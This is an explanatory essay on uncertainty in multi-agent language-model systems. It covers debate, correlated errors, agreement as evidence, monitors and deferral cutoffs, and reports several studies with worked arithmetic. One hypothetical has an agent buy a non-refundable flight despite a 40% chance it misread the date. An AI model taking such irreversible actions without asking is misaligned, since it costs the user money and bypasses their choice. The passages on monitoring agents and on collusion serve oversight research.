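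#### Carrying uncertainty through the network

Suppose that A's first claim about the kidney has a 70% chance of being right. After reading a right claim, B answers correctly 90% of the time, and after reading a wrong one, 20% of the time. B's overall chance of being right is

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 69%.

Whichever claim it has read, B gives one answer a probability of 80% or 90%, so a score based only on its reply understates the uncertainty. The calculation corrects this by including the uncertainty about A.

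Tracing uncertainty through an agent B requires estimating how B responds to right and wrong claims, using runs with known answers. An agent that reads three messages, each right or wrong, can face eight combinations, and one that reads ten can face 1,024. Real messages also mix true and false statements. UMAS carries a confidence from one round to the next, but it doesn't estimate the probabilities of an agent's responses to right and wrong claims.

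#### Bounding the drift

Hu and colleagues use "knowledge drift" to mean that the agents' reasoning gradually moves away from the facts as they exchange messages. They would accept either a statistical or a deterministic bound on this drift.

Developers can already compute a simple statistical bound. Suppose they collect 300 test questions on which most agents are right after the first round, and further debate leads the group to a wrong answer on 10 of them. The observed rate of drift is 3.3%, and with 95% confidence, the true rate is below about 6%. Even if debate had led to no wrong answers on the 300 questions, the bound would still be 1%.

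Such a bound holds only if real questions resemble the test questions, and changing a model or a prompt invalidates it. It is also an average, so the system could stay within 6% overall and still drift on 40% of questions about rare diseases. Conformal prediction, which Hu and colleagues mention as a promising example, gives a different kind of statistical guarantee.

A deterministic bound must hold in every run. Such a bound is nearly impossible for the content of a debate, since random sampling gives almost any reply some probability. Bounds on actions are more realistic. If a payment program rejects every transfer above $500, no single transfer can lose more than that, whatever the agents write to one another.

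#### Monitoring the system's states

The monitor would treat the run as a series of moves between a limited number of states. Hu and colleagues compare this to automata theory, the mathematics of machines that change state according to fixed rules.

In a debate, the states might be "divided", "united by new evidence" and "united without new evidence". Suppose a divided group has a 50% chance of remaining divided after each round, a 30% chance of uniting because of new evidence and a 20% chance of uniting without any. If the debate continues until the group unites, it will unite without new evidence in 0.2/(0.3 + 0.2), or 40%, of debates. The final answers may look equally confident either way, but a monitor that recognised the difference could require a source before the system returned an answer.

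Recognising the state is the hard part. A monitor has to determine whether a reply contains new evidence, and for long conversations that monitor would probably be another language model. Hu and colleagues warn that such judges have biases similar to those of the agents they judge. A proof about the three states doesn't help if the monitor often confuses them.

#### Tracing claims to their source

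Hu and colleagues also want a record of where information came from and how it contributed to a decision. An ordinary log records which messages an agent had read, but not which of them affected its reply. One could test this by removing a peer's message from the prompt and generating the reply again. The two-round kidney debate has six arrows between different agents, so testing each once would take six more calls, as many as the debate itself took. One repetition per arrow would rarely be enough, because replies vary randomly.

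#### Who sets the limits

Whether a bound of 6% is acceptable depends on the application. It could be fine for film recommendations and far too high for diagnoses, and Hu and colleagues want people to make that judgment. In February they gave the example of majority voting, which may suit content recommendation but fails in healthcare when a minority of experts has noticed something important.

They give people a role at every stage. Regulators turn ethical principles into technical requirements, experts build the measurements and guarantees, evaluators check the system with its users, and others monitor it in operation. AI moderators handle routine supervision and leave ethical dilemmas and exceptional cases to people. It is still an open question how a regulator should get from a principle to a number such as 6%.

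### Two objections and the replies to them

In the October paper, Hu and colleagues consider the objection that formal methods may not scale. Language models have huge numbers of parameters and behave randomly, and the interactions between agents change over time, so verifying a complete system is impractical. They accept this and propose checking the agents' arguments instead of the models. They cite doubly-efficient debate, a protocol by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras in which agents argue before a verifier that checks only a small, fixed number of steps. An honest agent can win with a reasonable amount of computation, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computation.

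This answers part of the objection, since the verifier's work doesn't grow with the length of the argument. But the proof shows that an honest agent *can* win, not that a given language model will play the winning strategy. The protocol also relies on agents disagreeing. In an ordinary debate, if all three agents believe that the blocked kidney grows, none of them will point the verifier to the faulty step. And the protocol is a way to judge an argument, but the demand was for a limit on how often a group goes wrong.

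The other objection is that probabilities may miss meaning and values. Hu and colleagues reply partly by pointing to semantic uncertainty, the idea behind semantic entropy, which helps with meaning but not with values. An even split between two answers has an entropy of 0.69 nats whether the question is which film to watch or whether to operate on a patient. In the UMAS tests, semantic entropy on final answers also did little better than chance.

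They also cite *Truthful AI*, a 2021 paper by Evans and colleagues, which proposes holding AI systems to a standard of avoiding negligent falsehoods. This standard does involve a social judgement about acceptable conduct, but deciding whether a falsehood was negligent usually requires someone to review afterwards what the system could have checked. The replies show that uncertainty scores need human standards beside them, which Hu and colleagues already accept. They don't show how to combine the two in one measure.

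### When a score comes too late

A better uncertainty score may be useless if it comes after an agent has done damage. Oh and colleagues point out that agents now make expensive bookings, change databases and issue irreversible commands.

Suppose a traveller asks an agent on a Monday for a flight "next Friday". The agent assigns a 60% probability to Friday of the same week and 40% to the Friday after, and buys a non-refundable ticket for the earlier date. A score computed after the run correctly puts the chance of error at 40%, but the traveller already owns the ticket. Before the purchase, the same estimate would have given the agent good reason to ask which Friday the traveller meant.

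Zhang and colleagues make the argument more generally. A mistake early in a chain of reasoning can ruin everything after it, so a model needs an uncertainty signal at the intermediate steps to go back or try another path. An agent also has to decide whether to answer from memory, use a tool or ask a person, and a score computed on its completed text comes too late for that choice. A single final score also can't capture how a system's situation changes with every reply from a user or a database.

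The argument applies mainly to systems that act during a run. If a debate only returns text, a score on its final answer is available before anyone acts on that answer. The score comes too late to improve the debate, but it can still prevent a wrong treatment.

Getting a useful score earlier is also difficult. Oh and colleagues identify four challenges and illustrate them with GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 on simulated customer service.

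The difficulties start with the choice of score, because hidden token probabilities and the compute needed for repeated runs are even greater obstacles in long tasks. Asking the agent how sure it is takes little compute, but its stated confidence tends to rise as the conversation gets longer.

Much of the text in a run comes from users and tools, and the agent's probabilities are a poor measure of how uncertain that text is. In these tests, a second language model played the customer, and the agent assigned markedly different probabilities to the customer's messages than that model did.

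Uncertainty can also fall during a run, for example when the agent asks a good question. Most existing methods add up or average the uncertainty of the steps, regardless of what each step was for. When Oh and colleagues averaged it this way, failed runs looked much like successful ones. In the telecom tasks, uncertainty even fell more sharply towards the end of the failed runs, so an agent using it to decide when to stop and ask would have become less likely to do so as it approached failure.

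Finally, researchers have little data for testing scores during a run. Of the 44 benchmarks that Oh and colleagues surveyed, only four evaluate every turn, and most of the others show whether a run failed but not exactly where. All this concerns single agents, and Oh and colleagues list multi-agent systems as an open problem.

Zhang and colleagues warn that a control mechanism that acts on an uncertainty score can amplify errors in the score, for instance when a vote weighted by bad confidences favours the wrong answer. An error that would be harmless in a report can then cause a wrong action. Zhang and colleagues also note that methods with good calibration over many questions often fail to separate right from wrong lines of reasoning on a single question, which an agent must do to choose its next step. Their survey adds little independent support on multi-agent systems, because its claim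 that uncertainty spreads between agents relies largely on the February paper by Hu and colleagues.

Defenders of after-the-fact scores can reply that the scores are still useful for audit and review. Suppose a system completes 10,000 cases a month and gets 500 wrong, and its reviewers have time to read 200. If they choose cases at random, they will find about 10 errors. If they read the 200 cases with the highest uncertainty scores, and a fifth of those are wrong, they will find 40. They can then correct records, warn the people affected and find weaknesses to fix before the next month.

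Hu and colleagues' own proposal needs analysis of completed runs. They object that searching logs for collusion is too slow to stop it, but they want people to monitor a working system for emerging patterns, which appear only over many runs. The statistical bound on drift also came from 300 completed debates with known answers.

The usefulness of a late score depends on whether someone can still undo the action. Oh and colleagues suggest that a coding agent could treat rising uncertainty after a change as a reason to restore the previous version. A score that comes a minute after the change is early enough if nobody has released the software in the meantime.

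## Is agreement among agents evidence that they are right?

Agents can agree because each worked out the right answer, or because they learned the same mistake or persuaded one another of it. Most uncertainty scores nevertheless treat agreement as certainty. Semantic entropy, for example, is zero when every sampled answer has the same meaning, and a unanimous vote looks safer than a split one.

### The arithmetic of agreement

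Suppose three agents answer questions with two options, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right in 0.7³, or 34.3%, of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44.1%. The majority is therefore right 78% of the time. All three are wrong in 2.7% of cases, so a unanimous answer is right 93% of the time.

Now suppose that the agents are perfect copies that always give the same answer, which is right in 70% of cases. The second and third agents then add no evidence that the first is right, because they also agree with it in the 30% of cases where it is wrong.

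Real groups fall somewhere in between. If r is the correlation between any two agents' errors, then averaging n agents removes as much random error as averaging a smaller number of independent ones:

effective number of agents = n / (1 + (n − 1) r)

When r is 0.5, three agents are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, and ten are equivalent to 1.8. Adding more agents never raises this number above 1/r, which is 2 here.

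The formula describes averages, so it doesn't directly give the accuracy of a vote. To work that out, suppose the three agents share a single answer in a fraction r of cases and answer independently in the rest. The correlation between their errors is then exactly r.

| Correlation r | Effective number of agents | Majority right | All three wrong | Unanimous answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 78% | 2.7% | 93% |
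| 0.2 | 2.1 | 77% | 8.2% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 74% | 16% | 76% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 70% | 30% | 70% |

Correlation weakens unanimity as evidence of correctness much more than it lowers the accuracy of the majority vote. At a correlation of 0.5, the majority is only four percentage points less accurate than with independent agents, but the group is unanimously wrong six times as often. A developer who looks only at accuracy could easily miss this increase in unanimous errors.

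Errors can be correlated even if no agent sees another's answer. Suppose three agents answer a set of questions independently. Half the questions are easy, and each agent is right on them 95% of the time. The other half are hard, and each agent is right on them 45% of the time. Over the whole set, the correlation between any two agents' errors (r) is still 0.30, and all three are wrong in 8.3% of cases. On the hard questions, the majority is right only 43% of the time, slightly less often than a single agent.

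### How often models make the same mistake

Agreement is still useful evidence on average. *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025) presents evidence that consistent answers are more likely to be correct, from tests on eight datasets of questions, summaries and database queries. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) calls consistency a good predictor of factuality in many cases, especially with enough samples. However, it also describes GPT-4 giving the same wrong response to repeated queries.

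More samples don't help when a model favors a wrong answer. If it gives the wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40%, the wrong answer wins a majority vote of three samples 65% of the time and a vote of 51 samples about 93% of the time.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, measured how much wrong agreement comes from such preferences. For each question, they used a model's other runs to estimate how often it gave each wrong answer. They then simulated runs by drawing each sample independently with those probabilities, and divided the simulated agreement in wrong runs by the real agreement. For GPT-4.1, the ratio was 81% to 93% on multiple-choice science questions and 59% to 78% on competition mathematics. For five open models, it was close to 100% on both.

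A stable preference for the wrong answer is therefore enough to explain most of the wrong agreement, although the method can't show where that preference came from. The difference between GPT-4.1 and the open models is harder to interpret because the two sets of data were sampled differently. As an uncertainty score, agreement had AUROCs between 61% and 85%, and Zhang, Tang and colleagues call agreement "graded evidence, not certification".

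*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether using different models solves the problem, based on existing answers from two public leaderboards. For every pair of models, the study counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions they had both answered wrongly.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
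|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues adjusted for company and, in the Hugging Face data, for architecture and size. Choosing strong models from different companies therefore reduces shared errors less than one might expect. For example, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

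The link between accuracy and shared errors may have more than one cause. Strong models get the easy questions right, so their remaining errors are probably on questions with one especially tempting wrong option. Mistakes in the answer key would also make accurate models appear to share errors, since they would all give the true answer and be marked wrong. In either case, two strong models that agree could still both be wrong, but mistakes in the key would make the problem look worse than it is.

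These percentages also differ from r because they leave out how often two models err on the same question. Suppose two models are each right 70% of the time and err independently, so both are wrong on 9% of questions. If they choose the same wrong option on a third of those questions, an answer they agree on is right 94% of the time. If they choose the same wrong option on 60% of them, the figure is 90%. If they also tend to err on the same questions, so that both are wrong on 20% of questions, it falls to 83%.

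A third test by Kim and colleagues comes closer to measuring r. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and a person rated a sample of the same pairs. The test treated the difference between a model's rating and the person's as the model's error. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these errors had a correlation of about 0.65, which would make the twenty models equivalent to only 1.5 independent ones. This probably overstates the problem, because any oddity in the person's ratings affects every model's error and makes the errors look more alike.

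### Agreement that comes from talking

Unlike the leaderboard models, agents in a debate see one another's answers, so they can also agree because some persuaded others, whether to a right answer or a wrong one.

Wu, Li and Li (2025) studied this in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* using logic puzzles in which each character is a knight, who always tells the truth; a knave, who always lies; or a spy, who may do either. The agents have to work out everyone's role. In one puzzle, Rachel says that she and Violet have the same role, and Violet says that Rachel is telling the truth. Each puzzle has a known solution, and the agents debate one character at a time, so the researchers can see where in the debate each agent changed its answer.

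Teams usually had three agents. Each agent first proposed a role for every character. The agents then argued about each character in turn and could revise their answers for that character before moving on. At the end, the team voted on every role, and a separate model broke ties. Wu and colleagues varied six things one at a time: team size, the mix of models, whether agents could see one another's confidence, discussion order, the number of passes and puzzle size.

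Accuracy rose a great deal. These figures count a puzzle as solved only if every role is right:

| Characters in the puzzle | Vote before debate | Vote after debate | Average agent before | Average agent after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17% | 69% | 35% | 77% |
| 6 | 6% | 47% | 27% | 56% |
| 8 | 3% | 36% | 23% | 45% |

The first vote did worse than the average agent, probably because two weak models could outvote a strong one. Debate gave the strong model a chance to explain its answer. Some of the gain after debate may also come from working through the puzzle again step by step, and none of the six experiments had an agent do that alone.

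The results on agreement are less encouraging, because agents that started in a wrong majority usually stayed wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected itself in 34.4% of these cases, GPT-5 mini in 30%, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in one of the teams, in only 3.6%. Agents that started in a correct majority ended with the right role more than 97% of the time. Corrections from a wrong majority were rare, but they raised a team's final accuracy more than any other change of position.

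Wu and colleagues attribute the low figures to majority pressure. That is plausible, but these agents already held the wrong view, so some may have failed to correct it just because the puzzle was too hard for them. A cleaner test would take an agent with a wrong answer and vary only whether its peers agree with it. The study also found that agents who were the only ones with a right answer kept it more readily than agents who were the only ones with a wrong answer gave it up, so the agents don't simply follow the group.

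Agreement and accuracy also moved in opposite directions. In a regression over 745 debates, larger puzzles were associated with lower accuracy but more agreement. Debates that began without a clear majority ended with higher accuracy but had less agreement along the way. Larger puzzles may have produced more agreement partly because they take more rounds, which gives a majority more time to form. Still, a user who treated agreement as a confidence score would have trusted these teams more on larger puzzles, which they were more likely to get wrong.

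#### The argument that debate adds nothing

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) go further in *Debate or Vote* and argue that the benefit of debate comes almost entirely from having several answers to vote on. They compared voting on five agents' first answers with several forms of debate that also ended in a vote. The table shows the averages over seven sets of questions.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
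| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote on first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds of debate | 70.5% | 67.6% |

For Qwen, the advantage of voting over debate comes from the two sets of arithmetic questions. On random arithmetic, voting on first answers got 99% right and debate got 76%. On the other five sets, two rounds of debate scored about one point higher than voting on average. With Llama, voting was also ahead on those five sets, by a little over one point.

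Choi and colleagues explain these results with a mathematical model. Each agent has a weight for every possible answer and gives each answer with a probability proportional to that answer's weight. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's weight for every agent, including itself, that gave that answer.

Suppose that five agents each start with a weight of 3 for atrophy, the right answer, and 2 for hypertrophy, so that each has a 60% chance of answering atrophy. As in the earlier calculation with equally weighted replies, debate leaves this chance at 60% on average, although a single round can raise or lower it. If all five agents answer atrophy, the weights become 8 and 2, and the chance rises to 80%. If only one does, the chance falls to 40%. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its present value.

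In the model, debate also makes agents agree more without making them more likely to be right, so agreement can be misleading as a measure of confidence. Since all the agents see the same answers, their beliefs move up or down together. In the example, the chance that two agents give the same answer rises from 52% to 54% after one round. If they hold their beliefs less firmly and start with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it rises to 59%. A majority vote also becomes slightly less accurate, because the answers are no longer independent. With the original weights, the majority is right 68% of the time before the debate and 67% after one round.

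The theorem depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that agents only count answers, so a sound argument has no more influence than a bad one. It also assumes that each agent's peers, on average, believe in the right answer as much as it does. In the tests with small models, the agents' average accuracy stayed nearly flat from round to round, as the theorem predicts. On the smallest logic puzzles, it more than doubled. The teams solving those puzzles mixed strong and weak models, and an agent can check for itself whether an argument about who is lying holds, so right answers had a better chance of spreading than wrong ones.

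Choi and colleagues also changed the rules of debate to favour right answers. When they used the answer key to stop agents from abandoning a correct answer, Qwen's average accuracy rose to 82% or more. Without the key, they had agents either keep any answer that matched the majority or adopt the majority's answer 30% of the time. Accuracy reached about 76%, better than ordinary debate but just below the simple vote. These rules also produce agreement by design, so if all five agents end up with the answer that three of them gave at first, the evidence for it is still a vote of three to two.

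To measure how strongly agreement supports an answer, a system should record its agents' answers before they talk. Later agreement deserves extra weight only if the agents had a reason to change their answers other than how many agents gave each one.

### Disagreement that carries information

Defenders of agreement as a signal can accept all this and look for better ways to test agreement. Agreement is stronger evidence when agents have good opportunities to disagree. Three methods create such opportunities, one by varying the question and two by varying the model.

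#### Varying the question

A model can repeat the same wrong answer to a question but get it right when the question is asked differently. DiverseAgentEntropy, a method from *Rethinking LLM Uncertainty* (Feng, Htut and colleagues, 2024), uses this to test a single model. It generates several questions that require the same knowledge as the original. For the kidney question, one might ask about the same patient in different words, and another might ask how long-term pressure affects kidney tissue. Each copy of the model answers one of these questions and the original.

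The copies then talk in pairs. In each round, an agent meets one whose answer differs from its own, reads that agent's question and answer, and decides whether to change its mind. The process stops when all agree, when every agent has kept its answer for two rounds, or at a fixed limit. Agents that changed their answers often count for less:

weight of agent j = (R − r_j + 1) / (sum of the same quantity over all agents)

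R is the number of rounds, and r_j is the number of rounds in which agent j changed its answer. The uncertainty score is the entropy of the weighted final answers. Suppose that after four rounds two agents answer "atrophy", one having never changed its answer and the other having changed it once, while a third answers "hypertrophy", having changed its answer three times. Their weights are 5/11, 4/11 and 2/11, so "atrophy" gets 82% of the weight and the entropy is 0.47 nats. With equal weights, the entropy would be 0.64 nats.

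Compared with methods that repeat the original question, DiverseAgentEntropy raised AUROC by 3.8% on PopQA, 5.2% on TruthfulQA and 7.5% on FreshQA, three sets of factual questions. Feng and colleagues also looked at 50 questions whose answers the model didn't know. The agents ended with "I don't know" in 54% of cases, failed to agree in 36%, and agreed on a wrong answer in 10%. That 10% is only five questions, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 22%, but it shows that agents can agree on a wrong answer even when they are asked varied questions.

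Feng and colleagues prove that the weighted answers approach the model's true belief as the numbers of questions and rounds grow. The proof assumes that the model has the knowledge to answer correctly and that nearly every round brings the agents closer to the correct answer on average. *Debate or Vote* assumes instead that a round of debate changes nothing on average. Each assumption could hold for its own system, because a differently worded question can bring out knowledge that another reply to the same question wouldn't. But a user who doesn't know whether the model has that knowledge can't tell whether the proof applies.

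#### Comparing models from different companies

If a model gives the same wrong answer however one asks, another model may still answer differently. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, turn this into a score. They sample several replies from the model under test and from a few comparable models, and measure how similar the replies are in meaning:

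- U(self) = 1 − average similarity among the model's own replies
- U(total) = 1 − average similarity between its replies and the other models' replies
- U(cross-model) = U(total) − U(self)

The first is the degree score. Suppose a model always answers "hypertrophy". Of four other models, one also always answers "hypertrophy" and three always answer "atrophy". The model's U(self) is 0, so it looks certain. Its U(total) is 0.75, all from disagreement between models.

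Hamidieh and colleagues present the total as the sum of self-consistency and cross-model disagreement. But under these formulas, U(self) cancels out of the sum, leaving only the model's average disagreement with the others. Inconsistency therefore raises a model's total only by making some of its replies differ from the other models' replies.

They tested the total with five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks, using ten replies for each score. On average, the total had a higher AUROC than self-consistency on every task. The largest gains, 13 to 15 points, were on questions that need several facts, questions in a conversation, and translation. On short factual questions, the total raised the AUROC from 59% to 70% for GPT-4o, but only from 53% to 58% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Cross-model disagreement was most useful where the model's own replies varied least. Among the 5% of replies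 with the lowest U(self), cross-model disagreement was clearly higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

The gains were smaller on tasks with many acceptable answers. Two good summaries can differ a lot, and the score counts that difference as uncertainty. The method works best when models give the same answer if they are right and different answers if they are wrong. The second condition is doubtful because models on the leaderboards often chose the same wrong option. Free-text questions allow more wrong answers than four-option questions, which may be why the method works as well as it does.

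The choice of models therefore matters. In the MIT EECS article *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, Hamidieh says that using models from different companies was the simplest way to get suitable variety and worked better than more complex approaches. In their paper, she and her colleagues warn that models with similar training data can make the uncertainty look too low.

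#### Collaborative entropy

The two scores above judge one model. Collaborative entropy, which Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose in *CoE*, gives a single score to a group of different models. Each model answers several times, and the method groups all the answers by meaning:

CoE = average semantic entropy of the models + Σ w_i × KL(p_i ‖ p̄)

p_i is the distribution of model i's answers over the groups, w_i is the model's weight, and p̄ is the weighted average of these distributions. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The first term is high when individual models give inconsistent answers, and the second is high when the models disagree with one another.

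If three equally weighted models are each certain, two of atrophy and one of hypertrophy, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.64 nats. If all three are certain of the same answer, CoE is 0, whether or not that answer is right. Sun, Wu and colleagues describe this state as "We are very sure" and prove that it is the only one in which CoE is 0.

With equal weights, the two terms add up to the entropy of p̄. Pooling the three models' answers in equal shares and computing semantic entropy once gives the same number. The separate terms are still useful for diagnosis. If a single model's answers vary, the question may be ambiguous. Models that each give a consistent but different answer can't all be right unless the question has several right answers.

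The evidence for CoE is mixed. On 200 trivia questions, its AUROC was 68.3% with two models and 77.2% with three, compared with 67.0% and 68.7% for the models' average semantic entropy. But CoE didn't improve the accuracy-rejection curve. With three models, the area under the curve was 0.121, compared with 0.123 for semantic entropy. Adding the third model lowered the accuracy of the answers under test from 57.5% to 37.5%, so the rise in CoE's AUROC doesn't by itself show that using more models improves the score.

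Sun, Wu and colleagues also describe a procedure for reducing CoE and report that it raised accuracy by 39%. The procedure puts all of each model's probability on its most likely answer, then gives more weight to models with low entropy. But after the first step every model has an entropy of zero, so by the published formula the weights never change. The lower CoE reflects no new evidence about the question, and it is hard to see where such a large gain in accuracy would come from.

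### Errors that leave no trace

These methods can expose a shared error if it is absent from some of the answers being compared. Rewording the question may reveal a mistake that depends on its wording. Asking a model from another company may reveal an error that comes from a single company's training. If agents talked one another into an answer, their first replies may show that they disagreed.

Some errors remain despite all of this. Suppose several models learned an outdated drug dose from the same widely copied guideline. They would give that dose in every sample, under every wording and before any debate. A correct dose from a reliable guideline would produce the same pattern. A score computed from the agents' outputs could not distinguish the two cases, whether it used the final answers, stated confidence or, like UMAS, every message of the run. A similar problem arises when all the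 agents read the same faulty search result, although a person could then trace the claim to its source.

Adding another model as a judge doesn't reliably help either. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked their wrong answers as correct when they matched its own. The overrating was often greater for models from the judge's own company.

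Finding errors that all the agents share takes information from outside the models, such as the current guideline, a laboratory measurement, a test that runs the program, or an expert's judgment. Reviewers who always start with the most uncertain cases may never reach the unanimous ones, so they would need to set aside time to check a random sample of those. If 8 of 100 sampled answers are wrong, the error rate among unanimous answers is probably between about 4% and 15%. Reviewers can use that estimate to decide how far to trust unanimous answers in general, but not to identify which of the unchecked ones are wrong.

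## Can an uncertainty measure decide when the system should act or defer?

Even if an uncertainty score ranked every wrong answer as more doubtful than every right one, someone would still have to choose the cutoff at which the system defers to a person. A cutoff that is too lenient lets mistakes through, while one that is too strict makes people spend time checking correct answers.

### Two early systems with fixed cutoffs

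*Evaluating Uncertainty-based Failure Detection for Closed-Loop LLM Planners* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes KnowLoop, a robot controller with a fixed uncertainty cutoff. GPT-4 plans a task, such as putting a phone in a drawer, and a robot arm carries out the steps. After each step, LLaVA, a model that reads images as well as text, answers from a camera image whether the step succeeded. If the entropy of its answer is above 0.6, the robot asks a person.

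When the robot always used LLaVA's answers, it completed the three test tasks in 30%, 50% and 10% of attempts. With the entropy cutoff, it completed them in 70%, 80% and 70%, and a person answered 22% to 32% of the checks. Some of that gain would come from a person's help even on randomly chosen checks, but the tests did not include that comparison. LLaVA was right on 76% to 81% of the checks left to it, compared with 26% to 58% when it answered all of them, so the entropy did identify checks it was more likely to get wrong. Zheng and colleagues let the user choose the cutoff.

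Han, Buntine and Shareghi (2024), in *Towards Uncertainty-Aware Language Agent*, set the cutoff from data. Their system, UALA, first answers from memory. If that answer is too uncertain, it searches Wikipedia or Google, and if the new answer is still too uncertain, it asks a person. To set the cutoff for HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need several facts, they collected questions the model had answered correctly and took the 90th percentile of its uncertainty on them. The system will therefore doubt about one in ten right answers, but the cutoff doesn't limit how many wrong answers pass, because it was set using only right answers.

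With ChatGPT, UALA answered 38.2% of the HotpotQA questions correctly using 403 tool calls, while an agent that used tools on every question answered 32.0% correctly using 2,114. Han and colleagues then simulated the person's help by filling in the correct answer wherever the model was still uncertain after its search, which raised accuracy only to 41.4%. They counted only exact matches as correct, so some of the remaining errors were probably correct answers worded differently, but the system evidently treated many wrong answers as certain.

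A cutoff on stated confidence was harder to set. Moving it between 10% and 70% made little difference, and the model made fewer than 100 tool calls. At 90%, the number of calls rose to 1,109 and accuracy fell from 37.2% to 34.4%.

Hu and colleagues cite both systems as preliminary ways to involve people in managing uncertainty, but neither cutoff came from a judgement about how much risk is acceptable.

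### Deriving the cutoff from costs

Let p be the chance that an answer is wrong, E the cost of acting on a wrong answer and R the cost of a review. Acting costs p × E on average. If the reviewer always finds the right answer, deferring costs R. The system should therefore defer when

p > R / E.

If a review costs $20, the cutoff for deferring is a 2% chance of error when a mistake costs $1,000 and a 20% chance when a mistake costs $100.

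Reviewers also make mistakes. If the reviewer would be wrong with probability h, deferring costs R + h × E, and the system should defer when p > R/E + h. With h at 5%, the first cutoff rises from 2% to 7%. If the reviewer is no more likely to be right than the system, a review wastes money however doubtful the answer is. Lin and colleagues make the same point about agents in general, arguing that control depends on whether stepping in now would change the outcome, which differs from how likely the run is to fail.

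The rule needs a calibrated probability. If answers with a reported 2% risk of error are wrong 10% of the time, each costs $100 on average, five times the price of the review the system skipped. A score with a perfect AUROC could still be miscalibrated.

In practice, the number of reviewers often sets the cutoff. If staff can read 200 cases a month and the 200th most doubtful case has a 4% risk of error, the operator is in effect treating one mistake as equal to 25 reviews, whether or not anyone chose that ratio.

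A system that acts several times in one run needs more than a cutoff for each step. Ten steps that each carry a 2% risk would all pass a 2% cutoff, but the chance of at least one mistake is 18% if the errors are independent and 2% if they always occur in the same runs. Lin and colleagues show that good calibration at every step doesn't imply good calibration for the run. In their tests on runs of up to 50 steps, pooling all the steps also hid overconfidence that appeared only in late steps, so a cutoff fitted to the pooled data could be too lenient near the end of a run.

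### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on calibrated probabilities. The guarantee concerns a set of answers, however, and not the single answer on which the system would act. The split version works like this:

1. Choose an error target, here 5%, and collect 99 questions with known answers that nobody used to build or tune the system.
2. Run the whole debate on each question and pool the agents' probabilities, so that each option has one probability.
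3. Give each question a score of 1 minus the pooled probability of its right answer. A high score means that the agents gave the truth little chance.
4. Sort the scores and take number (99 + 1) × 0.95 = 95, counting from the smallest. Suppose it is 0.82.
5. For a new question, keep every option whose own score would be 0.82 or less, which means a pooled probability of at least 0.18.

| Pooled probabilities of three options | Options kept | Decision |
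|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.06, 0.04 | 1 | act |
| 0.55, 0.40, 0.05 | 2 | defer |

This works because, if the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, its unknown score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when all 100 scores are ordered from smallest to largest. It therefore has a 95% chance of ranking among the first 95. In those cases, the score is at most 0.82, so the set contains the right answer.

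This argument doesn't require the agents to be accurate. If they assigned probabilities at random, the set would still contain the right answer at least 95% of the time, but it would usually have to include most of the options.

### Conformal social choice

*From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applies this procedure, as "conformal social choice", to debates. Each agent states a probability for every option, and the system averages them with equal weights. Suppose three agents give atrophy probabilities of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.15, and hypertrophy probabilities of 0.05, 0.35 and 0.80. The averages are 0.55 for atrophy and 0.40 for hypertrophy. A majority vote would return atrophy by two to one, but the averages also reflect how strongly the third agent disagrees. Both exceed a cutoff of 0.18, so the system keeps both options and defers.

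The system acts when one option remains and sends the options to a person when several remain. Sometimes none remain. In mathematics with a 10% error target, for example, an option needed a pooled probability of about 87% after the last round to remain, and if none reached that level, a person had to review the question from scratch.

Wang and colleagues ran four-round debates between Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B. The models answered questions with up to ten options from eight MMLU-Pro subjects, and questions with four options from LogiQA (logical reasoning) and GPQA (graduate-level science). The researchers used half the questions in each subject for calibration and half for testing. With a 5% error target, the sets contained the right answer in 93.0% to 97.6% of cases, depending on the subject and round. Giving more weight to the more confident agents changed these rates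 by only 0.6 points on average.

The first two columns of results below describe a system that acts as soon as a single option remains. The third describes one that acts as soon as all the agents agree. Both accuracies exclude cases that the system settled only in the last round. The last two columns give the share of cases with unanimous agents at the end in which more than one option remained in the set.

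| Subject | Single option reached | Accuracy, single option | Accuracy, agreement | Wrong consensus flagged | Correct consensus flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 98% | 95% | 95% | 11% | 1% |
| Physics | 87% | 96% | 91% | 71% | 8% |
| Chemistry | 79% | 97% | 90% | 83% | 19% |
| Economics | 74% | 94% | 88% | 62% | 27% |
| Psychology | 54% | 95% | 84% | 91% | 43% |
| Engineering | 53% | 96% | 83% | 88% | 41% |
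| Health | 34% | 93% | 85% | 88% | 69% |
| Law | 6% | 90% | 68% | 98% | 96% |
| LogiQA | 26% | 89% | 76% | 91% | 74% |
| GPQA | 35% | 92% | 75% | 87% | 62% |

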